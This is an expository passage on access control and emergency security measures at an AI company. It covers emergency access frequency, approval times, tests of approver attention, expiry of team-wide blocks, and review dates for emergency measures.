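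Hospitals have used emergency access systems for years. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) found that staff at one hospital used emergency access far too often for it to count as an exception. The reasons they entered were often standard phrases of no use to a reviewer, and there were too many entries to check. An AI company can avoid this by treating frequent use as a fault in the permissions. If engineers use emergency access for the same system three times in a month, the platform role should probably include short-term access to it.

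The company could aim to answer 95 percent of access requests within an hour during working hours. This is better than targeting the average, which can look good while a few people wait for days. Each approver needs a deputy, preferably in another time zone. If neither answers in time, the system can grant low-risk access for a few hours and log it. A request for the weights should instead go to a third person and never be granted automatically.

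Approvers under time pressure may stop reading what they approve. The security team can test for this by adding a few fake requests that they should refuse, such as one from a salesperson who wants the training code. With 2,000 manual requests a month, 20 tests would add 1 percent to the work. If approvers let half of them through, the second signature protects the company much less than the company thinks.

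Emergency blocks on whole teams need expiry dates as much as restrictions on one suspect do, because the officer who imposed them turns to other work and the people affected assume the blocks are now policy. If a block on outside uploads takes half an hour a day from each of 300 people, and everyone forgets to lift it for six months (about 125 working days), the company loses 18,750 hours, nearly ten people's work for a year.

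Some emergency measures shouldn't end on a fixed date, because the danger may not have passed. Anthropic's teams could return to their old work only when they had met the criteria, and Amodei said the company would extend its training delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress by January. A criterion keeps a company from stopping too early, but the emergency work can continue for months if nobody checks whether the team has met it. The company should set both a criterion and a date by which the reviewer must decide whether to end the measure. For a block that affects a whole team, two weeks is probably long enough to learn whether it is still needed.
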